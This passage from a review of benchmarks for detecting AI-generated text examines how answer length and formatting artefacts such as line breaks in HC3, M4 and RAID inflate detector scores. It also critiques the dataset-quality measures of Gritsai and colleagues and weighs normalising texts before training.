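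Answer length also affects other measurements. Guo and colleagues measured vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, and people scored higher in every part of HC3. This ratio falls as a collection grows, because common words repeat, so shorter answers would raise it even if people and ChatGPT had identical vocabularies. Over the whole English half, people used more different words than ChatGPT (79,157 to 66,622) in less text, which is good evidence of a real difference. But on general-knowledge questions, where human answers are about a quarter as long as ChatGPT's, the ratio is very little evidence of one.

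The giveaway phrases in HC3, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" from ChatGPT and "Nope" from people, really are typical of their writers, but a cheating student would delete ChatGPT's phrases first.

When Guo and colleagues removed every sentence that contained such a phrase from both the training and test texts, RoBERTa's F1 on full answers fell only from 99.82 to 99.79 in English and from 98.79 to 98.14 in Chinese. The classifier that uses GLTR's token rankings lost more in Chinese, falling from 89.61 to 86.51. The length gap and any formatting differences were still there, so RoBERTa's small loss doesn't show that it had learned a general difference between human and machine writing.

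Baidya and colleagues tried to remove the length gap by pairing each human answer in HC3 with a ChatGPT answer whose word count was within 20% of the human answer's. They did the same for their own collection of ELI5 answers by people and Mistral. The table gives the AUROC of four classifiers. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, uses more than 60 measurements of style and predictability here, and the random forest uses 22 simpler measurements.

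| Classifier | Trained and tested on HC3 | Trained on HC3, tested on ELI5 | Trained on ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
| Small neural network | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.843 |
| XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Random forest | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.634 |

HC3's human and AI answers remained almost perfectly separable after the matching, so either length was never essential or the matching did not fully remove differences in it. The small network, which detects short sequences of tokens and has under 5 million parameters, did as well as RoBERTa on HC3. It did much worse on the other collection, but a change of subject can't explain much of the drop, because 69% of the HC3 questions in this test also come from the ELI5 forum. The new generator could explain it, as could differences in how the two copies of the forum's answers were prepared.

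The matching seems to have been looser than it sounds, since it removed only about 1% of the HC3 texts. If every ChatGPT answer were used once and were at most 20% longer than its human partner, ChatGPT's average length could be at most 1.2 times the human average, but in the counts by Guo and colleagues it is 1.39 times. Dropping 1% of the texts could close that gap only if the dropped ChatGPT answers averaged roughly 2,500 words. Baidya and colleagues may have used some ChatGPT answers several times, which could put copies in both the training and the test set, or they may have let some unmatched pairs through.

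### Scoring the quality of a dataset

Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, looked for more general signs of flaws in 15 datasets, including HC3, M4 and MAGE but not RAID. They compared how the same changes affected human and machine texts. In one test, they replaced about 70% of the tokens with synonyms and measured how far this moved each text's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the text's meaning. In another, they shuffled the sentences.

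A third test uses intrinsic dimension. When a model represents a text's tokens as points in space, the intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which those points spread out. The researchers calculated it over a sliding window along each text and compared the results for human and machine texts. In all three tests, a score near zero is supposed to mean that the two kinds of text behave alike.

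| | HC3 | M4 (English) | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.264 | 0.107 | 0.094 |
| Shuffling sentences | 1.167 | 0.483 | 0.310 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| F1 of a trained mDeBERTa | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.835 |
| F1 of Fast-DetectGPT | 0.972 | 0.881 | 0.654 |

HC3 scores worst on every measure and MAGE scores best. HC3 is also the easiest dataset for detectors, and MAGE is the hardest. Gritsai and colleagues conclude that every dataset they analysed fails at least one of their tests and that none can be used to assess detectors reliably.

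The ranking is more convincing than the verdict. They give no passing score, so it is unclear what failing means. A dataset could also do badly because people and models really do write differently, which is what a detector should pick up.

The individual measures have problems too. The intrinsic-dimension score is the difference between two divergences, one from the human distribution to the machine distribution and the other in reverse. For two bell curves of equal width, these divergences are equal however far apart the curves are, so the score would be zero even if the two kinds of text were easy to tell apart. RuATD has the highest shuffling score, 14.0, but its texts have a median length of under 100 characters, so many of them can't have more than a few sentences to shuffle.

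M4's middling scores did not reveal the double spaces in its abstracts. General measures like these can show that two sets of texts differ, but someone has to look at the texts to find out why.

### Normalising before training

The formatting shortcut is easy to remove. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa on each of their ten collections, with and without normalising, and tested it on all ten. Normalising lowered the average macro-F1 on the training collection from 0.981 to 0.907 and raised the average on the other collections from 0.662 to 0.692. The gap between the two averages shrank by about a third, mostly because the score on the training collection fell.

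The benefit was much larger where the shortcut had been strongest. A RoBERTa trained on any of the three collections of abstracts with line breaks had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on each of the four collections unrelated to M4, which is the score for giving every text the same label. Normalising raised the average to 0.652, which is still poor but better than guessing.

The shortcut may also help explain two other failures. Doughman and colleagues trained a classifier on M4's abstracts, and it failed on another dataset. Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on davinci-003's abstracts, and it flagged most human writing from other sources as machine-generated, though the RoBERTa they trained on ChatGPT's abstracts did not flag most human writing from Reddit.

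A subtler remedy worked less well. The researchers gave less weight to training texts that the 27-feature classifier already labelled correctly with confidence, so that RoBERTa would learn mainly from the rest. On the SemEval abstracts, the classifier was confident about almost everything, so hardly any text kept much weight, and RoBERTa gave every text the same label.

Normalising can delete real evidence when formatting is part of how a generator writes. If a chatbot often uses long dashes or divides its answers into many short paragraphs, normalising removes those habits along with the accidental line breaks. A benchmark's makers can avoid some of this by finding out where each difference comes from. For example, they could join the broken lines of the human abstracts but keep the paragraphs.

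Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend that benchmark makers normalise human texts before release and publish the 27-feature classifier's score with the data. Across their ten collections, that score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how many of the HC3 detector's verdicts the formatting edit reversed. It did not predict how badly a detector trained on a collection would do elsewhere, so a low score does not guarantee that detectors trained on a benchmark will work well.

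### How far the problem extends

The audit covers only English scientific writing, and it examined texts from only one of the four main benchmarks, M4. Its largest effects come from a single source, arXiv abstracts, while M4's peer reviews barely change when normalised. Neither result shows whether M4's Urdu news or Reddit answers contain a similar clue. The audit's two authors also worked on the earlier survey, so the audit and the survey are not independent.

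Dugan and colleagues had noticed numbered lists in RAID's generated recipes and line breaks at regular intervals, but judged that these had little effect on detection, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy acknowledge. The results for added paragraph breaks mostly support that judgment, since nine of the twelve detectors changed by less than three points.

Those twelve detectors, however, were not trained on RAID, so they could not have learned its particular formatting. A classifier trained on RAID could learn it, and Dugan and colleagues left open how much this had helped in the 2025 competition.

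RAID's human abstracts also come from a scraped copy of arXiv, and one of its detector thresholds suggests that they may have the same line breaks as M4's. To keep false positives at 5%, the HC3 detector needed a threshold of 0.007 for abstracts and at least 0.219 for every other domain. It therefore gave human abstracts unusually low scores for being machine-written, although they are formal and well organised, much like ChatGPT's answers. Line breaks would explain both these low scores and why the detector's best result in RAID was on abstracts. Counting the line breaks in RAID's human and machine abstracts would confirm or rule this out in a few minutes.
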